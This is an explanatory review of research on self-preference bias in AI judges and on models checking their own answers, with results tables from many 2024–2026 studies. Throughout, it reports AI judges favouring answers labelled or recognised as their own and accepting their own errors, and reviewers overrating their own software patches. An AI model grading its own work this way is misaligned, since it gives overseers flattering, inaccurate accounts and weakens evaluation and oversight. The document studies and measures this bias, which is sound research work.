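Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models were less biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. This result and the finding that harmful self-preference rises with ability can both be true, because the two measures have different denominators. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the strong judge's answer was better on 90 pairs and it chose that answer 95 times, so its DBG score would be +5, despite a harmful rate of 80%. A weak judge whose answer is better on 20 pairs, and which chooses itself 60 times, would score +40. If its choices had nothing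 to do with quality, its harmful rate would be 60%.

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of request, again with Llama-3.1-70B as the opponent:

| Judge | Probability given to its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 3.3 |
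| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model gave worse answers a probability of almost exactly 50%, whether they were its own or another model's, as it would if it were guessing. The larger models supported their own worse answers much less often, but about half of the support that remained in the largest model was specific to its own answers. Self-preference therefore accounted for a larger share of the errors that larger models made in their own favour.

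### Judges and contestants in 2026

The models in these controlled tests are mostly from 2024 or earlier. The evidence on newer models is mixed, and it comes from benchmarks in which some of the judges were also among the models being evaluated.

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service. The researchers removed the models' names from the results, then had GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max score each result out of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were also among the nine models tested. For each of these two, the researchers measured how much higher it scored its own results than the other models' results. To allow for differences in strictness between judges, they compared this gap with the same gap in the other two judges' scores.

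GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own results an average of 7.90 and the other eight models about 5.05, a gap of 2.85 points. The other two judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 8.11 and the other eight about 6.09, a gap of 2.02. So GPT-5.6 Sol favoured itself by 0.83 points, even though it gave itself a lower score than the other judges did. By the same measure, Grok 4.5 favoured itself by only 0.11 points.

The 0.83 points mattered because GPT-5.6 Sol finished first, ahead of Claude Opus 5 by 0.42. Both other judges put Opus first. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Opus 6.40, compared with 8.15 and 8.29 from the others, and ranked the related model GPT-5.6 Luna second, while the others ranked Luna fourth.

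This could still be a disagreement about quality, because the requests had no reference answers and no person scored the results. GPT-5.6 Sol may be marking down faults in Opus's work that the other judges miss. Brueckner and colleagues say they can't separate such a disagreement from favouritism for Luna, and the same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for itself.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of self-preference. It ranked 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require tools such as search engines and databases, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with Gemini as the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Opus 4.6, its predecessor. This comparison tests whether a judge favours a closely related model, not whether it favours its own answers, and the top models' scores were close enough for small differences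 between judges to change their order.

The scoring method may also explain the different result. The judges in *MCP-Atlas* checked each answer against a list of facts that a correct answer had to contain, 4.7 on average, instead of giving an overall mark. Such a list works much like a reference answer and leaves a judge less room to reward anything other than content. *K-Bench* used the same general criteria for every request, so its judges had to decide what a good result would contain.

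### What a wrong verdict costs

Why a judge chose the wrong answer doesn't matter to someone who needs to know which of two answers is correct. Even if Qwen2.5-72B judged its own mistakes on MATH500 the same way as any others, it would still give them a probability of about 34% when comparing them with correct answers. In training, too, a model that rewards its own wrong answers will learn to repeat them, whether it favoured them because they were its own or failed to detect the errors.

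The reason a judge picks its own wrong answer matters more when the judge is ranking models. A judge that is only poor at hard questions can accept wrong answers from any model, though it may still favour some models for other reasons. A judge that also prefers its own answers gives one model an extra advantage, and *K-Bench* shows that this can decide which model ranks first.

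## Does the preference come from style, recognition or a label?

Self-preference seems to have several causes. The best established is a label telling the judge that a text is its own, which usually raises the score even when another model wrote the text. Without a label, an answer's wording still has some effect, but judges also tend to choose the answer they agree with, which can look like favouritism. Tests from 2026 only weakly support the 2024 idea that judges favour text they find predictable.

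### Rival explanations

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that a judge favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own. They had models judge summaries of news articles. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. This correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may write in a certain style because it considers that style good, and would then prefer the style in anyone's text.

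Also in 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a different explanation, that a judge favours text with low perplexity, meaning text it can easily predict. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the judge assigns to the text's tokens. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a perplexity of 1/√0.16, or 2.5.

A model writes by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. A judge that favoured predictable text would favour its own answers without recognising them, and would rate another model's answer just as highly if it were equally predictable.

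A judge may also favour an answer because it agrees with the content, or because the prompt names the judge as the author. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What the judge responds to | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Signs that it wrote the text | Disguise the signs and keep the content |
| Familiarity | Predictable wording, whoever wrote it | Compare its own and others' texts at equal perplexity |
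| Agreement | A conclusion it would reach itself | Give both answers the same style |
| Label | A statement about who wrote the text | Put true and false labels on the same text |

### Changing the wording

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reworded answers while keeping their content. They tested five judges, ranging from Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-V3, on multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Each model chose an option and explained its choice, and each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the judge which of the two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising it correlated with preferring it, with a coefficient of 0.63.

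When the researchers replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge recognised it less often and chose the correct rival answer more often. The edits don't seem to have made the answers worse, since human raters found the original and edited versions equally good in a sample of 500. The same edits changed the verdicts much less when the judge had written neither answer. Rewriting programs in a different style, without changing what they did, had a similar effect.

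So wording matters, but this test can't separate recognition from familiarity, because swapping a model's word for a synonym also tends to raise the text's perplexity, especially for the model that wrote it. Some detectors of AI text rely on this effect, which gave Mahbub and Feng the idea for the edits.

Their next test does help to separate the explanations. They had the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. If style or familiarity were the main cause, self-preference should have fallen, but both self-preference and self-recognition rose. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. (Some of the rise could also come from arguments that lost force in the rewriting.)

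This result suggests another possible explanation for the 0.63 correlation. If a judge identifies whichever answer it agrees with as its own, and also prefers that answer, then identification and preference will be correlated even if recognition has no influence on the preference.

Mahbub and Feng also set style against agreement. The judge wrote an explanation for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, which they had now explained themselves, while the two smaller judges became more likely to keep their original, wrong option. Mahbub and Feng attribute the larger judges' behaviour to self-recognition. But larger models probably write more convincing explanations than smaller ones, and a judge that chose the better explanation would behave the same way.

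### Matching length, perplexity and recognition

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests for self-preference in a format that leaves little room for taste. The judge reads one answer and one criterion, such as "no commas", and decides whether the answer meets it. The researchers had 12 judges mark one another's answers on three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests. HealthBench has medical conversations and more subjective criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference for that benchmark.

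One study divided each judge's false positive rate on its own answers by its average rate on unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient to both. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly judged that its own programs passed 128 of the 337 tests they had failed, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs. Its ratio of 20 was by far the highest in the study. Seven of the other judges had ratios between 1 and 2. On IFEval, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

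A strong model's mistakes may be hard for any judge to spot, which would inflate the ratio. To check, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups they report for the strongest models. It was zero in the group the judges found easiest.

They then tested whether length, perplexity or recognition explained the bias. Length made a large difference on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio across all judges rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's programs to 5.32 for the longest quarter. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and on IFEval there was no steady trend. Longer programs are probably harder to check, but that alone doesn't explain why a judge misses more errors in its own programs.

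The tests of perplexity and recognition used the nine judges with public weights, so they leave out GPT-5 and the Claude models. These are the ratios:

| Answers compared | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the quarter with the lowest perplexity | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Judge's own answers that it recognised | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| Judge's own answers that it did not recognise | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

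If familiarity fully explained the preference, the ratio would be about 1 among answers of similar perplexity. On LiveCodeBench it was 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61, so something else must contribute. The ratios near 1 on the other two benchmarks are less informative, because these nine judges showed little self-preference there to begin with. Judges also rarely assign high perplexity to their own answers, so the other three quarters contain too few of those answers for a useful comparison.

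Dividing the programs by whether the judge recognised them showed a much clearer difference, with a ratio of 1.88 for those it recognised and 0.72 for the rest. But the researchers divided only the judge's own programs this way. A judge may claim a program as its own because it believes the program is correct, and that belief would then explain both the claim and the lenient marking. To separate the effect of recognition from the effect of this belief, the researchers would also need to know how the judge marked other models' programs that it mistook for its own.

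### A label without any style

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues removed style from the comparison by having the judges score selections of prewritten sentences instead of finished stories. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or stylistic feature for a story. Each model chose 20 as the most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times.

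The models still had characteristic preferences. A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection with 50.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the first experiment, each model judged all 300 selections without knowing who had made them. It scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, the connections between the elements, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the largest gap in the opposite direction, scoring its own selections 0.90 points lower than the rest.

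To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers fitted a model in which each score is the sum of

overall average + effect of judging one's own selection + judge's leniency + selecting model's quality + quality of that selection,

plus random variation. The estimated effect of judging one's own selection was 0.18 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06, when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly every selection one of two neighbouring scores.

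Removing judges after seeing their scores could itself produce such a result, so the researchers also analysed all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. Average blind self-preference was again not significant, but it varied substantially between judges, so some may still favour their own selections while others mark them down.

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs for each judge, consisting of one selection of its own and one by another model that it had scored almost equally. They showed the judge one selection at a time and described it either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The average scores were:

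| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, and the true author made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Comparing these scores with the blind ones shows whether a judge was rewarding its supposed work or penalising everyone else's:

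| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges, like the first two in the table, raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Opus and DeepSeek only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

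The effect was smaller and less uniform for longer texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, rewrote them all in a similar style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

The anonymous labels also keep a model's reputation from affecting the scores. Chae and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Saraf and colleagues that labelled blog posts with the names of real models. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini to undervalue itself, but both judges may just have been reacting to the names. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* instead told models that they were a different model, and their preferences followed the identity they had been given rather than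 the true one.

Chae and colleagues see their results as support for self-recognition in a broad sense, because the preference depends on whether the judge treats a text as its own. They also argue that familiarity doesn't explain the preference, since a judge should have found its own selections the most familiar but did not favour them. This second argument is weaker, because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and none of the judges had written the sentences. The experiment shows that a label can create a preference when there is no difference in style, but it can't show how much style matters in ordinary text.

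The selections and proposals had no correct answer either, so it's still unclear whether a label could lead a judge to accept a wrong sum. The risk is greatest in systems that ask a model to improve its own draft, because the prompt usually labels the draft as the model's own.

### Recognising an author

Self-recognition can explain a preference only if models can recognise their own writing. By late 2026, some could do this very well, at least down to the company. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. They gave five models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without any list to choose from. These are the percentages of texts for which each model named the correct lab:

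| Model | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from the other eight labs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

Recognising which lab's model wrote a text is much easier than recognising the particular model. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually naming an older model from the same lab. Of the models tested, only GPT-6.1 Sol recognised its own lab's texts more often than other labs' texts. Opus 5.5 identified the lab for 95.7% of the texts from its own lab, Anthropic, compared with 97.7% for OpenAI and 99.7% for Google.

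A judge's ability to recognise a text is not evidence that it favours that text. A teacher may know a student's handwriting and still mark the work fairly. Desai and colleagues asked about authorship directly, but a judge asked which answer is correct may not take authorship into account. To show that recognition causes favouritism, a study would have to change whether the judge recognises a text, keep the text's quality the same, and measure the change in score. The synonym test comes closest, but it also changes familiarity.

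Desai and colleagues report in a footnote that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored Sol's stories above Opus's, and they take this as a sign that recognising their own writing had little effect on the models. The footnote accompanies a test of whether the models could tell AI stories from human ones, so the scores appear to measure detection rather than quality, and are not evidence for or against either model favouring its own writing.

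### Relatives, imitators and shared errors

A judge may also favour models that resemble it. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, the judge gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about six times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. For programs by GPT-5, also from OpenAI, it was about nine times as likely. The exact ratios are uncertain, because two of the paper's comparisons give quite different estimates of how much GPT-5, as a judge, favours related models. Self-recognition can't explain why gpt-oss-120B was more lenient to GPT-5 than to its own programs. Related models may instead misread a problem in the same way, so the judge misses the error.

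Testing for family favouritism also requires comparing a judge with judges from other families. On HealthBench, two larger Gemma models overrated the smallest one, Gemma 3 4B, by 3 and 4 points out of 100, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general. But the unrelated judges Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-30B overrated it by 3 and 5 points. Gemma 3 4B is a better example of family favouritism, because it overrated the two larger Gemma models by 8 and 6 points, and no other judge overrated either of them by even one point.

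Models from different companies can become similar through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named Claude as the author of at least 89% of the texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Fable had correctly named Kimi's developer, Moonshot, for 93% of the texts by an earlier version, Kimi K2.5. The change is consistent with Anthropic's reports that the developers of both models distilled Claude, although a detector may also name a familiar lab when it doesn't recognise a new model. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which judges favoured models trained on data the judges had generated. A judge from a different company may therefore not be independent of the model it grades.

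Even unrelated judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, a concern Goel and colleagues raised in the title of their 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Pombal and colleagues measured the overlap among five judges from different families, using only criteria that every model's answer had failed. The right verdict was always "not met", so any agreement beyond chance had to come from judges accepting the same failures. Krippendorff's α, which like κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on IFEval, though the IFEval figure comes from only 60 items.

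Suppose two judges each accept 20% of failed answers. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of failed answers, so the second judge would miss 20% of the errors that the first missed. With an α of 0.15, both would accept about 6.4%, and the second judge would miss 32% of the first's missed errors.

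## Can a model find the error when asked to check its own answer?

A model that checks its own answers finds some of its errors but accepts many others. Models usually judge their own answers less accurately than other models' answers, and stronger models have often accepted a larger share of their own mistakes. In tests from early 2026, leading models reviewed their own software fixes and expected 61–77% of them to work, but only 22–35% did. In most of the studies below, a model judges one answer at a time instead of choosing between two.

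### Early studies

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models answer questions, then showed each model its own "proposed answer" and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability the model assigned to "(A)" P(True). When their largest model (52 billion parameters) gave one of its answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Smaller models were nearly always worse at judging their own answers.

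Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. (When a calibrated judge gives answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right.) Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. Smaller models' answers were the easiest for models of every size to judge, probably because smaller models make more obvious mistakes.

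Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, let the model change its answer. It answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, without any outside information. These are some of the accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
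|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When GPT-3.5 changed a GSM8K answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Some earlier studies reported large improvements from self-review, but they used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA this way, but it didn't have to judge whether its own answers were right, and a model that learns its multiple-choice answer is wrong can improve just by guessing again.

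*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that self-correction works at temperature 0 with an unbiased prompt. But Huang and colleagues had already tested Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo at temperature 0, with a prompt saying that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and both models got worse. The wording of the prompt affected the size of the drop. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% on GSM8K with that prompt, but only to 91.0%, a drop of one question out of 200, when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain.

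To correct an error, a model has to find it and then fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two steps separately on 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2. In one solution, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting four words alphabetically. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the right step (or correctly reported no mistake) in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2, checking its own work, did so in 24.7% at best.

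The researchers then used a program to delete the faulty step and have PaLM 2 write that step again until it produced a different one. On problems about tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% when the program deleted a random step. Deleting the faulty step also helped more than deleting a random one on the other four tasks. PaLM 2 could therefore often correct a mistake once the program had deleted the faulty step, even when it couldn't find that step itself.

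### Second attempts in 2026

Newer models don't always get worse when they review their answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on GSM8K, yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) and questions about cause and effect. A second attempt lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Whether it helps depends on the accuracy of the first answers, a, the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, r, and the share of correct answers that it spoils, h:

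change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah.

On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its correct ones to wrong ones. But 89% of its first answers were correct, so it corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159. With the same two rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would gain about 15 percentage points. An accurate model has many more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct, so checking helps only if the model very rarely changes a correct answer.

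A model can manage that by never changing anything. OLMo-3-7B got 533 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right, and when the prompt asked it to reply KEEP or CHANGE, it changed none of its answers. (In 432 cases it gave no explicit decision, and the program kept the answer by default.)

A model can do better on a second attempt without having found an error in the first. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but the first score is so low for school mathematics that the first prompt or the answer format may have been at fault. Huang and colleagues found this problem in an earlier study of a writing task. When they improved the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and the self-corrected version scored 75.1%.

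*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also suggests that finding and correcting errors are fairly separate abilities. An older Claude model detected 10% of its errors and GPT-3.5 detected 82%, yet both corrected a larger share of their errors than a stronger DeepSeek model did. A model can solve the problem correctly on a second attempt without noticing what was wrong with the first. We therefore need to have the model judge its original answer to measure whether it recognises its errors.

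### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues measure how useful such verdicts are with what they call verifier gain. It estimates how much a system could improve by generating answers until the checker accepts one, and it equals the checker's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the solver's own accuracy:

gain = at / [at + (1 − a)f] − a,

where a is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f is its false positive rate.

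If a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right and a checker accepts 95% of the correct ones, the checker accepts 57 correct answers. If it also accepts 70% of the 40 wrong answers, or 28, its precision is 57/85, or 67%, a gain of about 7 points over the solver's 60% accuracy. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, or 12, its precision is 57/69, or 83%, a gain of about 23 points. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gain of zero.

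The gain also depends on how accurate the solver already is. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the first checker in this example adds only about 2 points, although it is just as good at checking as before.

Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on all 144 solver-checker pairings of 12 models, giving the solver up to ten attempts at each problem. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and its predictions were better with ten attempts than with three.

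### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

The full study used 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Sixteen were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other 21 had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and, in some families, to reason at length. The main comparison used these post-trained models as checkers.

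The nine tasks were GSM8K, problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, logic formulas (3SAT), and four sets of questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. Each checker wrote a chain of thought before its verdict. The prompt described the checker as a teacher and the answer as a student's, so the model was not told that the answer was its own.

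On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that they or others in their family gave, but a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers from other families. Post-training similarly made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves.

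Gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic than on factual questions. Matrix multiplication also showed little gain, probably because the obvious way to check a product is to calculate it again.

Part of the difference between a model checking its own answers and checking those of other model families may come from the quality of the answers rather than from which model wrote them. A strong model's own answers contain few errors, and those errors are hard to spot. The answers from other families include those of very small models, which are easier to check and leave more room for improvement.

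Lu and colleagues found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. This supports the idea that a checker makes the same errors as related models, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of strength. The family labels are also imprecise. The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its own model R1, so some models treated as unrelated were related.

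A fairer test has several models check the same sets of answers. In *PROVE* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models answered questions about medical images, then checked their own answers and one another's. The score is the chance that a checker rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 on its own answers, and the other three scored between 0.642 and 0.648 on theirs. Each model's score was lower on its own answers than on any other model's.

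Each of the four checkers did worst on its own answers, which is good evidence that a model has particular trouble with its own errors. If the cause were that one model's answers were the hardest to check, all four should have done worst on that model's answers. A model that misreads an image when answering may well misread it again when checking. GPT-5.4's score shows that a good checker can still be useful on its own answers.

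### Why stronger models miss more of their own errors

The simplest explanation for the rising false positive rate is that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to find. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* calls this the "error depth hypothesis". A weak model may get a problem wrong through an arithmetic slip, which it can catch by redoing the calculation. A strong model rarely makes such slips, so more of its errors come from misunderstanding the problem, and it is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks. The false positive rate is calculated only over wrong answers, so it can rise even as the total number of mistakes falls.

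Lu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Their keyword search found signs of checking in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but rarely in those of the older model families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek also gained least from a separate check. If a model has already removed the errors it can recognise, it will find few more when asked to check again.

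This explanation is probably incomplete. The families differ in many other ways, and the phrases don't show that the model corrected anything. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models do after reaching a first answer in their chain of thought, and found that over 90% of their reflections confirmed an existing answer. Many of those answers were correct, but if checks during solving rarely change an answer, they can't be removing many errors. Both these checks and the separate one may fail because the model repeats the reasoning that led it to the wrong answer.

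### Does self-checking improve with scale?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, seem to have found the opposite, that larger models benefit more from checking themselves. They had base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and rate them, then measured how much accuracy improved when they kept only the highly rated answers. The smallest models gained almost nothing. With some rating methods, the gain grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

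However, the benefit that grew was measured relative to the room for improvement. A model that improves from 90% to 93% gains fewer points than one that improves from 60% to 70%, but it closes more of the distance to 100% (30% rather than 25%). Song and colleagues found no similar trend in the absolute gain, which is closer to what verifier gain measures, so the two studies can both be right.

Lu and colleagues also reply that Song and colleagues used older models. Lu and colleagues say they too found larger gains from self-checking in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 than in the newer reasoning models. Song and colleagues tested only base models in their main experiments, so their results can't show what happens after a model learns to reason at length.

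In both studies, the benefit of self-checking depended on the task. On trivia questions, it improved the Qwen2 models by less than one point at any size. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, it improved Qwen2-72B from 8.8% to 25.8%. The three smaller Qwen2 models didn't improve on the puzzles, which suggests that even an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out reliably.

### Tests on frontier models

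Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each task requires changing real software, on average 107 lines across about four files. A second copy of the same model reviewed the finished patch and estimated the probability that it worked. The reviewer could explore the code but had no access to the test results.

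| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked | Chance of rating a working patch above a failed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The last column is more worrying because it shows that these reviewers were barely better than guessing at telling good patches from bad ones, whereas a developer can correct for a reviewer that is always too optimistic by lowering its estimates. The models did at least as well when they estimated their chances before writing any code, although the differences were too small to be significant.

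All the reviewers were overconfident about every model's patches, so favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain most of the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own.

Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced the share of failed patches that received an estimate of at least 70%, from 72% to 45% across the three models. For one failed patch, the ordinary reviewer estimated 85%, while the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and estimated 25%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling them apart. The other two models seemed to improve slightly, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

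Models also strongly tend to accept their own answers in other fields. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models checking their own answers to questions about medical images, and found that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. At that ratio, a model that rejects 5% of its correct answers would accept about 75% of its wrong ones.

In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) describe a model as "a poor judge of its own proof" but a competent judge of another model's. Their 300 tasks come from research papers in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of cases. Asking again therefore gave little information about which accepted proofs were doubtful, though the unanimity doesn't mean the proofs were wrong.

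Critiques from a second model were much more informative. The researchers ran the same proof-writing system on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which solved 162 and 165 tasks respectively. They then had one model critique the other's proof eight times, and submitted the critic's proof instead if no more than half of the critiques were favourable. This solved 213 tasks, four fewer than a perfect choice between the two proofs would have. These totals imply that exactly one of the two proofs was correct in 107 tasks, and that the method chose it in 103 of them.

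Both are Gemini models, so useful criticism can come from a different model made by the same company. But the study doesn't report how well the method works when a model critiques its own proofs, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from using a different model.

### Training a model to check itself

The weakness isn't permanent, because developers can train models to assess their own work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's researchers noticed that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They therefore had the model write an assessment after each proof, and rewarded both:

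reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score.

The proof score is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor faults and 0 for a failed one. The assessment score is high if the model's own mark matches the checker's and the faults it lists are real. A model that writes a failed proof and accurately explains why it fails can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. A model still earns the most by writing a correct proof and recognising that it is correct.

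After this training, the model usually identified the real faults in proofs it couldn't complete. When it rated its own 32 attempts at a problem and picked the best, the chosen proofs were much better than average. The checker that scored these proofs came from the same training process as the model, so both could miss the same errors, but human experts separately confirmed the model's best competition proofs.

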